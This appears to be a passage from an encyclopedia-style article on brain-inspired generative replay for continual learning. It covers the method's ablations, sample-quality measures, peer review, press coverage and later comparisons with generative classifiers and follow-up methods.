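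The first of these referees also objected that the baseline already included distillation and asked for a comparison with the original method of Shin and colleagues. Van de Ven and colleagues reran the baseline with single labels instead of distillation. Its accuracy fell, but not by enough to change their conclusions.

For the revised paper, van de Ven and colleagues added the modifications one at a time to plain generative replay, to test whether each was sufficient, and removed them one at a time from the full method, to test whether each was necessary. They did this for permuted MNIST (five runs) and for both CIFAR-100 scenarios (ten runs).

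Of the modifications, internal replay had the largest effect, both when added and when removed. No single modification matched the full method on permuted MNIST or in Class-IL on CIFAR-100, and removing any except replay-through-feedback lowered accuracy. On both problems, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

Conditional replay and gating depended especially on the other modifications. Gating probably depended on conditional replay because, without it, the network draws a code and a mask independently at random, so the code may suit a cat while the mask is the one for lorries. With conditional replay, the network chooses a class and uses that class's mask.

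Replay-through-feedback is the exception because its purpose is to save a second network, and the full method was about as accurate without it. When the researchers combined BI-R with SI, they did find a small benefit:

| | With replay-through-feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 0.904 ± 0.005 | 0.892 ± 0.004 |
| Class-IL on CIFAR-100 | 0.344 ± 0.002 | 0.334 ± 0.002 |

The difference on CIFAR-100 is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference on permuted MNIST is less than twice its standard error and comes from only five runs, so it could be due to chance.

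No single modification was essential in Task-IL on CIFAR-100. Van de Ven and colleagues took this as further evidence that forgetting is much easier to prevent in that scenario.

These tests answered the referees' main complaint. The referee who had refused to recommend acceptance now recommended it, but still thought that none of the modifications was new on its own.

### The quality of the replayed samples

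The referee who had warned of a "bag of hacks" also wanted evidence that the modifications improved the generator, with separate measures of the quality and diversity of its samples. This was hard to provide because plain replay generates images, while internal replay generates lists of 1,024 features that nobody can inspect by eye. The usual measures for a VAE, such as reconstruction error, don't allow a fair comparison either, because pixel errors and feature errors are different quantities.

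Van de Ven and colleagues adapted three existing measures of generator performance so that they could evaluate generated images and generated features with the same classifier. This separate classifier had the same frozen convolutional layers as the tested networks, and they trained it on all 100 classes at once. Generated images entered at its input layer, and generated features entered above its convolutional layers.

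The modified Inception Score uses the judge's predictions for $N$ = 10,000 generated samples:

$$\text{mIS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_g)\,\|\,p(\cdot)\big)\right)$$

Here $p(\cdot\mid x_g)$ is the list of class probabilities for sample $g$, and $p(\cdot)$ is the average of these lists over all samples. If the judge gives every sample the same probabilities, the score is 1. If it assigns every sample to one class with certainty, and all 100 classes come up equally often, the score is 100.

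The modified Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated samples with the 10,000 real test images. It uses the activity in the judge's last hidden layer, and measures how far apart the two groups are in their means $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{mFID} = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_r-\boldsymbol{\mu}_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

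A distance of zero means that the means and covariances match exactly.

BI-R produced better samples than plain replay on both measures. A substantial part of the improvement came from internal replay, but the other modifications and their combination also contributed.

Since each of these measures gives only a single number, neither can separate quality from diversity. A generator might produce excellent cats and nothing else, or a wide range of animals that are all slightly wrong. For this reason, van de Ven and colleagues also computed precision and recall curves. They sorted the real and generated samples together into 20 clusters, and recorded the share of real samples $P(\omega)$ and of generated samples $Q(\omega)$ in each cluster $\omega$. For a range of values of $\lambda$, they calculated

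$$\text{precision} = \sum_{\omega}\min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_{\omega}\min\big(P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose the real samples are split evenly between two clusters, cats and dogs, but the generator produces only cats. At $\lambda = 2$, precision is 1 because everything the generator produces is realistic, and recall is 0.5 because it misses the dogs, which are half of the real samples. In the actual experiment, the modifications improved precision and recall to a similar extent.

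The judge is somewhat biased toward internal replay. Internal replay trains the decoder to reproduce the output of the frozen convolutional layers, which is also the input to the judge's upper layers, whereas plain replay trains its decoder to match pixels. But the classifier that must be able to recognize the old classes also works from the convolutional output, so the measures do capture the kind of quality that matters for replay.

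### Why replay and SI work well together

Van de Ven and colleagues attributed the difference between generative replay and methods such as EWC and SI to where each one stores its memory of earlier classes. EWC and SI store it entirely in the parameters. Generative replay stores it in the network's outputs by learning to produce example inputs and the answers that should go with them, so the parameters can change freely as long as the network still gives those answers.

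Keeping everything in the parameters may be especially difficult in Class-IL. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can keep just the few features that distinguish them. If it may later have to tell cats from classes it hasn't been trained on, any feature of a cat could turn out to matter, so it has to preserve all of them. *Three types of incremental learning* adds another possible reason. A network that learns 0 against 1, and then 2 against 3, never compares a 1 with a 2. Replay provides that comparison, but protecting the network's parameters does not.

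Replay depends on a generator that captures enough of what the old classes were like, while EWC and SI depend on correctly identifying the parameters that mattered. Van de Ven and colleagues suggested that the two approaches complement each other because their weak points differ. They also pointed out that the brain appears to use both, stabilising individual connections and replaying memories across regions.

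None of the experiments tested this hypothesis directly. It is consistent with both the large gain from adding SI to BI-R in Class-IL and the lack of any gain in Task-IL, where BI-R had left little forgetting for SI to prevent.

### Limits of the experiments

Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledged that all their experiments involved classifying images. They expected most of the findings to carry over to other kinds of input, since the MNIST experiments used no tools made for images. Internal replay would be harder to transfer because sound or text would need its own pre-trained layers, and it was unclear whether replaying the output of those layers would work. Conditional replay and gating would need changes wherever class labels are missing during training. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, replay was already common but relied on stored experiences. The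 researchers left for future work the question of whether generated experiences could replace stored ones.

Van de Ven and colleagues measured only average accuracy, which mainly reflects forgetting. It doesn't directly show whether earlier learning speeds up later learning, whether later learning improves performance on old tasks, or how compactly the network stores what it knows. A referee had complained that the first manuscript reduced continual learning to the problem of forgetting. The researchers conceded that the other questions may be more interesting in Task-IL, where an engineer can avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each task. They defended the measure for Class-IL, arguing that preventing forgetting there was still an unsolved problem.

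## Reception, later tests and influence

### From "brain-like" to "brain-inspired"

Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias submitted their manuscript to *Nature Communications* under the title of the workshop version, which began "Brain-like replay". Two of the three anonymous referees objected to the term. One argued that replaying hidden representations did not make a model brain-like, and that the manuscript neglected much of what is known about replay, including when the hippocampus reactivates memories and how it interacts with the cortex to select them. The other found the claim perhaps "too bold" because the models were at their core ordinary deep learning models, and asked for testable predictions or a comparison with experimental data.

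The authors accepted the criticism and changed "brain-like" to "brain-inspired". The second referee had also asked how gating only the decoder could be biologically plausible. The authors replied that they had done this out of necessity and had taken only the general idea of context-dependent processing from the brain.

In the published article, van de Ven and colleagues still offered the method as a model of replay in the brain. They argued that it showed replay could work on fairly complex problems without stored data, and conjectured that the brain also generates what it replays. But they acknowledged that their method replays unconnected snapshots, whereas the brain replays sequences of activity in the order of the original experience. At a referee's suggestion, they discussed a 2018 method by Parisi and colleagues that does replay sequences. That method stores its features in a network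 that grows new neurons for each new experience, and van de Ven and colleagues doubted that it would scale to problems as large as theirs.

In their review *Replay in Deep Learning*, Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), including Siegelmann, listed more differences between replay in deep learning and in the brain. They counted the 2020 method among those closer to biology because it replays processed representations instead of raw images, but found that deep learning had not explored partial replay, in which the brain reactivates only part of an experience, and had ignored replay during REM sleep. The brain also favours some memories over others, such as those linked to reward or fear, whereas BI-R picks old classes at random.

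The review also describes some evidence for the conjecture that replay is generative. In a 2010 experiment with rats in a maze, replay included shortcuts that the animals had never taken. This shows that replay can do more than repeat past experience, but combining known places into a new route is much simpler than inventing a new example of a category.

Daniel Barry and Bradley Love tested generative replay of categories in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* (2022). They thought the 2020 network was too small and had too little training to represent human vision. It had only five convolutional layers, its pre-training covered ten kinds of object, and its images were tiny. They used VGG-16, a large image classifier already trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and taught it ten new categories from much larger photographs.

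Rounds of training represented days, and replay took place during the "nights" between them. For each category, Barry and Love fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the activity that the training photographs produced at a chosen layer, then drew new patterns from it to replay. They were testing whether replay would help the network recognise new photographs, not whether it would reduce forgetting, since the network learned all ten categories together.

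Replay helped most when it started from a late layer, whose activity resembles that of the lateral occipital cortex, and least when it started from the earliest layer. This is consistent with the benefit of internal replay in the 2020 paper. Replay was also most useful early in learning. Barry and Love noted that nobody had yet found evidence of generative replay of categories in the human brain, or evidence that replay is what protects people and animals from catastrophic forgetting.

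### Press coverage

The universities' press releases were less cautious than the article. According to UMass Amherst's *The Brain’s Memory Abilities Inspire AI Experts*, the researchers reported that they had "successfully addressed" a major, long-standing obstacle to improving AI. In the article, however, they called Class-IL an unsolved problem, and their best result on CIFAR-100 was far below joint training. The release also used the phrase "brain-like replay", which the researchers had dropped from the article.

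UMass Amherst also reported that generative replay lets a system "generalize learning from one situation to another". Van de Ven's example was a network that first learns to tell cats from dogs, later learns to tell bears from foxes, and can then tell a cat from a fox. The example fairly describes Class-IL, but it doesn't show that earlier learning makes later learning faster or better, a kind of transfer the article did not explicitly address.

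In Baylor College of Medicine's *How we remember could help AI be less forgetful*, Tolias said the network generates abstract representations instead of detailed images, and that replaying "just a few" of them can be enough. This combines two separate findings. The experiments with very few replayed samples used plain generative replay of whole digit images. The CIFAR-100 experiments did use internal replay, but they replayed 256 samples at every training step. Tolias also said the team was already running an experiment to test some of the method's predictions about the brain.

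### Dependence on pre-trained layers

The referee who objected to calling hidden representations brain-like also questioned the frozen, pre-trained layers. The referee called using them to simulate development "an important oversimplification" and suspected that the network might not be able to learn without them. The referee also pointed out that the experiments did not show whether the network could learn very different kinds of input.

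Van de Ven and colleagues replied that the MNIST networks had no pre-training and still learned continually. They largely conceded the point for CIFAR-100. In the article, they say that the rigid layers probably limit the network's ability to learn images unlike natural photographs, and that the same is true of the brain to some degree. The MNIST experiments only partly address the objection because they did not use internal replay, the most influential of the five modifications, and so could not show whether it works without pre-training.

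In *Progressive Latent Replay for efficient Generative Rehearsal* (2022), Pawlak, Szatkowski and colleagues tested internal replay on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Internal replay failed when the early layers had no pre-training and kept changing. When the researchers froze these layers after the first task, it did about as well as standard generative replay and needed less computation. They also found that accuracy on the later problem dropped significantly when they pre-trained the early layers on fewer CIFAR-10 classes.

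Malware offers a test much further from natural photographs. Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, tried 11 continual learning methods on two collections of malicious software. Drebin contains Android programs, and EMBER contains Windows programs. The inputs were lists of program properties, such as the permissions a program requests. In the Class-IL tests, the network started with 10 malware families from Drebin or 50 from EMBER, and then learned more in small groups, up to 18 and 100. The scores below are averages over all stages:

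| Method | Drebin (%) | EMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 45.3 | 26.6 |
| Standard generative replay | 55.1 | 26.9 |
| BI-R | 58.7 | 26.7 |
| iCaRL (stores real examples) | 96.2 | 62.8 |
| Joint training | 99.0 | 87.7 |

BI-R did better on Drebin than any other method that stored no data, but far worse than joint training. On EMBER, it did no better than training with no protection against forgetting. In Task-IL, it beat standard generative replay on EMBER (86.9% against 80.8%) but did worse on Drebin (95.9% against 99.1%).

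Pre-training can't fully explain these results, because almost every method did badly in Class-IL. Rahman and colleagues suspected that malware data are harder to model. Families in EMBER overlap heavily and differ greatly in size, and the properties of a working program constrain one another in ways that a generator may not capture. The results weaken van de Ven and colleagues' expectation that most of their 2020 findings would carry over to other kinds of input.

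### Does class-incremental learning need replay?

In 2020, van de Ven and colleagues suggested that a network might need some form of replay to distinguish classes that never appear together in its training data. Eight months later, van de Ven, Li and Tolias published an alternative that uses no replay and stores no data.

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class $y$ given an image $x$. In Class-IL, this probability depends on which classes the network has seen recently. If the latest batch contains only cows and horses, then "cow or horse" is always the right answer for that batch. Van de Ven and colleagues instead trained a separate VAE for each class, to learn $p(x\mid y)$, which measures how likely that class is to produce a given image. The cat model trains only on cats, so learning about cows later can't damage it. To classify an image, the system combines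 the models with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all classes are equally common, the system picks the class whose model gives the image the highest likelihood. If the only classes are cat and dog, and the cat model gives a likelihood three times that of the dog model, the image has a 75% probability of showing a cat.

A VAE can't calculate this likelihood exactly, but most codes contribute almost nothing to it, since they decode to images that look nothing like $x$. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws $S$ codes $z_s$ from the encoder's distribution $q_y(z\mid x)$, where the useful codes are likely to be:

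$$p(x\mid y)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_y(x\mid z_s)\,p(z_s)}{q_y(z_s\mid x)}$$

Dividing by $q_y$ corrects for having sampled those codes more often. With $S$ = 10,000 and 100 classes, classifying a single test image requires a million decodings. Training takes less computation than with replay, but classification takes much more.

The study also included streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA), a much simpler method. It keeps a running average of the features of each class, along with one covariance matrix that describes how the features vary together in all classes. Van de Ven and colleagues consider it a generative classifier too, because it implicitly treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points:

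$$p(x\mid y)=\mathcal{N}(x\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_y,\Sigma)$$

SLDA models every class as a cloud of the same shape, so it can only draw straight boundaries between classes. It also can't learn new features, so it depends on a pre-trained network for good ones.

The researchers compared the methods on four Class-IL problems. MNIST and CIFAR-10 involved no pre-training, so SLDA worked on raw pixels there. CIFAR-100 used the same pre-trained layers as the 2020 paper. CORe50 consists of video frames of objects from ten classes, and its feature extractor came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each CORe50 image appeared only once during training. The final accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

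| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 19.92 | 18.74 | 7.96 | 18.65 |
| Standard generative replay | 91.30 | 17.21 | 9.22 | – |
| BI-R | – | – | 21.51 | 60.40 |
| BI-R with SI | – | – | 34.38 | 62.68 |
| SLDA | 87.30 | 38.35 | 44.49 | 70.80 |
| Generative classifier | 93.79 | 56.03 | 49.55 | 70.81 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

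The generative classifier and SLDA clearly outperformed BI-R on both problems where the researchers tested it, even when BI-R was combined with SI. The generative classifier used about as many parameters in total as generative replay. It also did well with a single code per class instead of 10,000, scoring 45.0% on CIFAR-100.

BI-R might have lost to the generative classifier only because its generator was worse. To check whether generative replay in general has this problem, van de Ven and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on images or features generated by the generative classifier's own VAEs. It scored 85.9% on MNIST, 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 33.8% on CIFAR-100 and 47.9% on CORe50, well below the generative classifier in every case. Unlike in normal replay, the classifier saw no real data, which made the test harder, but the VAEs never had to learn from their own output, which made it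 easier. The results suggest that a generative model of this quality is more useful for classifying images directly than for producing training data.

The L2M contract that funded the 2020 paper also supported this study and *Three types of incremental learning*, the wider comparison from 2022. In that comparison, BI-R slightly beat the generative classifier in Class-IL on the five pairs of digits (94.4% against 93.8%), and also beat methods that stored 100 real images per class. On CIFAR-100, however, BI-R scored 25.8%, while the generative classifier scored 46.8%, close to the 49.8% of joint training.

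By then, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias had revised the claim about replay. In *Three types of incremental learning*, they suggest that Class-IL may require either replay or template-based classification, in which a system learns a template for each class and picks the class whose template best fits the image. The template can be an average of stored examples or a generative model. With templates, the system compares old and new classes when it classifies an image instead of during training.

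BI-R still had an advantage in the other two scenarios, where the researchers did not use the generative classifier. On CIFAR-100, its Task-IL score of 79.1% was the highest of any method and about the same as joint training's. In Domain-IL it scored 30.3%, the best result without stored data, but replaying stored images reached 39.0%.

The researchers left BI-R out of another test, in which one pair of digits gradually gave way to the next. Without clear task boundaries, a method that relies on a copy of its old network has no obvious point at which to update the copy. The researchers updated other methods every 100 steps, but expected BI-R's accuracy to fall sharply on this schedule because its generator would not have time to learn. The generative classifier needed no changes and scored 92.1%.

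### Later versions of the method

Pawlak and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for internal replay. Early layers forget more slowly than later ones, so the researchers reasoned that the early layers needed less rehearsal. In progressive latent replay, the generator produces features for several depths of the network, and many of the replayed samples enter at a later layer, so the layers before it do not have to process them.

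On CIFAR-100, with fully connected layers of the same size as in the 2020 paper, the new method raised accuracy from 15.9% with internal replay to 20.3% and cut the number of parameter updates during replay by almost half. Another setting cut the updates by two-thirds and reached 20.1%. All three accuracies are below the 21.5% that van de Ven and colleagues reported for the full BI-R.

The gain Pawlak and colleagues reported probably came from the generator rather than from using the early layers less often. They had to train the generator to reproduce the network's activity at every depth, which gave it more detailed targets. When they replayed stored features in a simpler test with two tasks, using the early layers less often left accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

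Hu and Rostami (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning Using Generative Experience Replay Based on Time-Aware Regularization*, changed the loss function instead. BI-R gives the reconstruction and latent terms the same relative weight for a class learned one task ago as for a class learned nine tasks ago, although the older class has been through many more rounds of generation and relearning. Hu and Rostami reduced the weight of both terms with the age of the class:

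$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha(\hat{t})\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{recon}}+\beta(\hat{t})\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{task}}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the number of tasks since the class first appeared, which the method works out from the classifier's prediction. The best results came from approximately

$$\alpha(\hat{t})=0.8\,e^{-\hat{t}}+0.2,\qquad \beta(\hat{t})=0.8\,e^{-10\hat{t}}+0.2$$

Both weights start at 1 for the current task. For a class from the previous task, the reconstruction weight falls to about 0.49 and the latent weight almost to its minimum of 0.2.

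This change raised BI-R's accuracy from 21.0% to 24.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.5% to 94.6% on the pairs of digits. The network became slightly worse at the newest task but remembered older ones better, so the advantage grew as tasks accumulated. The CIFAR-100 score is still about ten points below that of BI-R with SI.

Kim (2025), in *Teaching AI to Remember*, examined where BI-R loses accuracy. Kim trained four versions on CIFAR-100 in the Class-IL scenario, with and without internal replay and with and without SI, and measured accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again after all ten tasks.

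The version with both internal replay and SI forgot the least, while the other three still forgot drastically. But it also had the lowest accuracy immediately after training. Kim concluded that the two techniques protect old knowledge but impair new learning. Kim also suggested that they work well together because SI limits how far the parameters drift, which may help the network keep generating accurate representations to replay.

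The loss in new learning may be smaller than it appears. In Class-IL, a network that has forgotten its old classes tends to assign every image to one of the newest ones. This raises its score on the newest task because it avoids mistaking new classes for old ones. Some of the apparent loss could therefore come from the network still treating the old classes as possible answers.

Kim also used the silhouette score to measure how well the network's last hidden layer separated the classes. The score is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, and it was near 0 for all four versions. Kim suggested that internal replay increases this overlap, but the classes also overlapped in the versions without internal replay, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.
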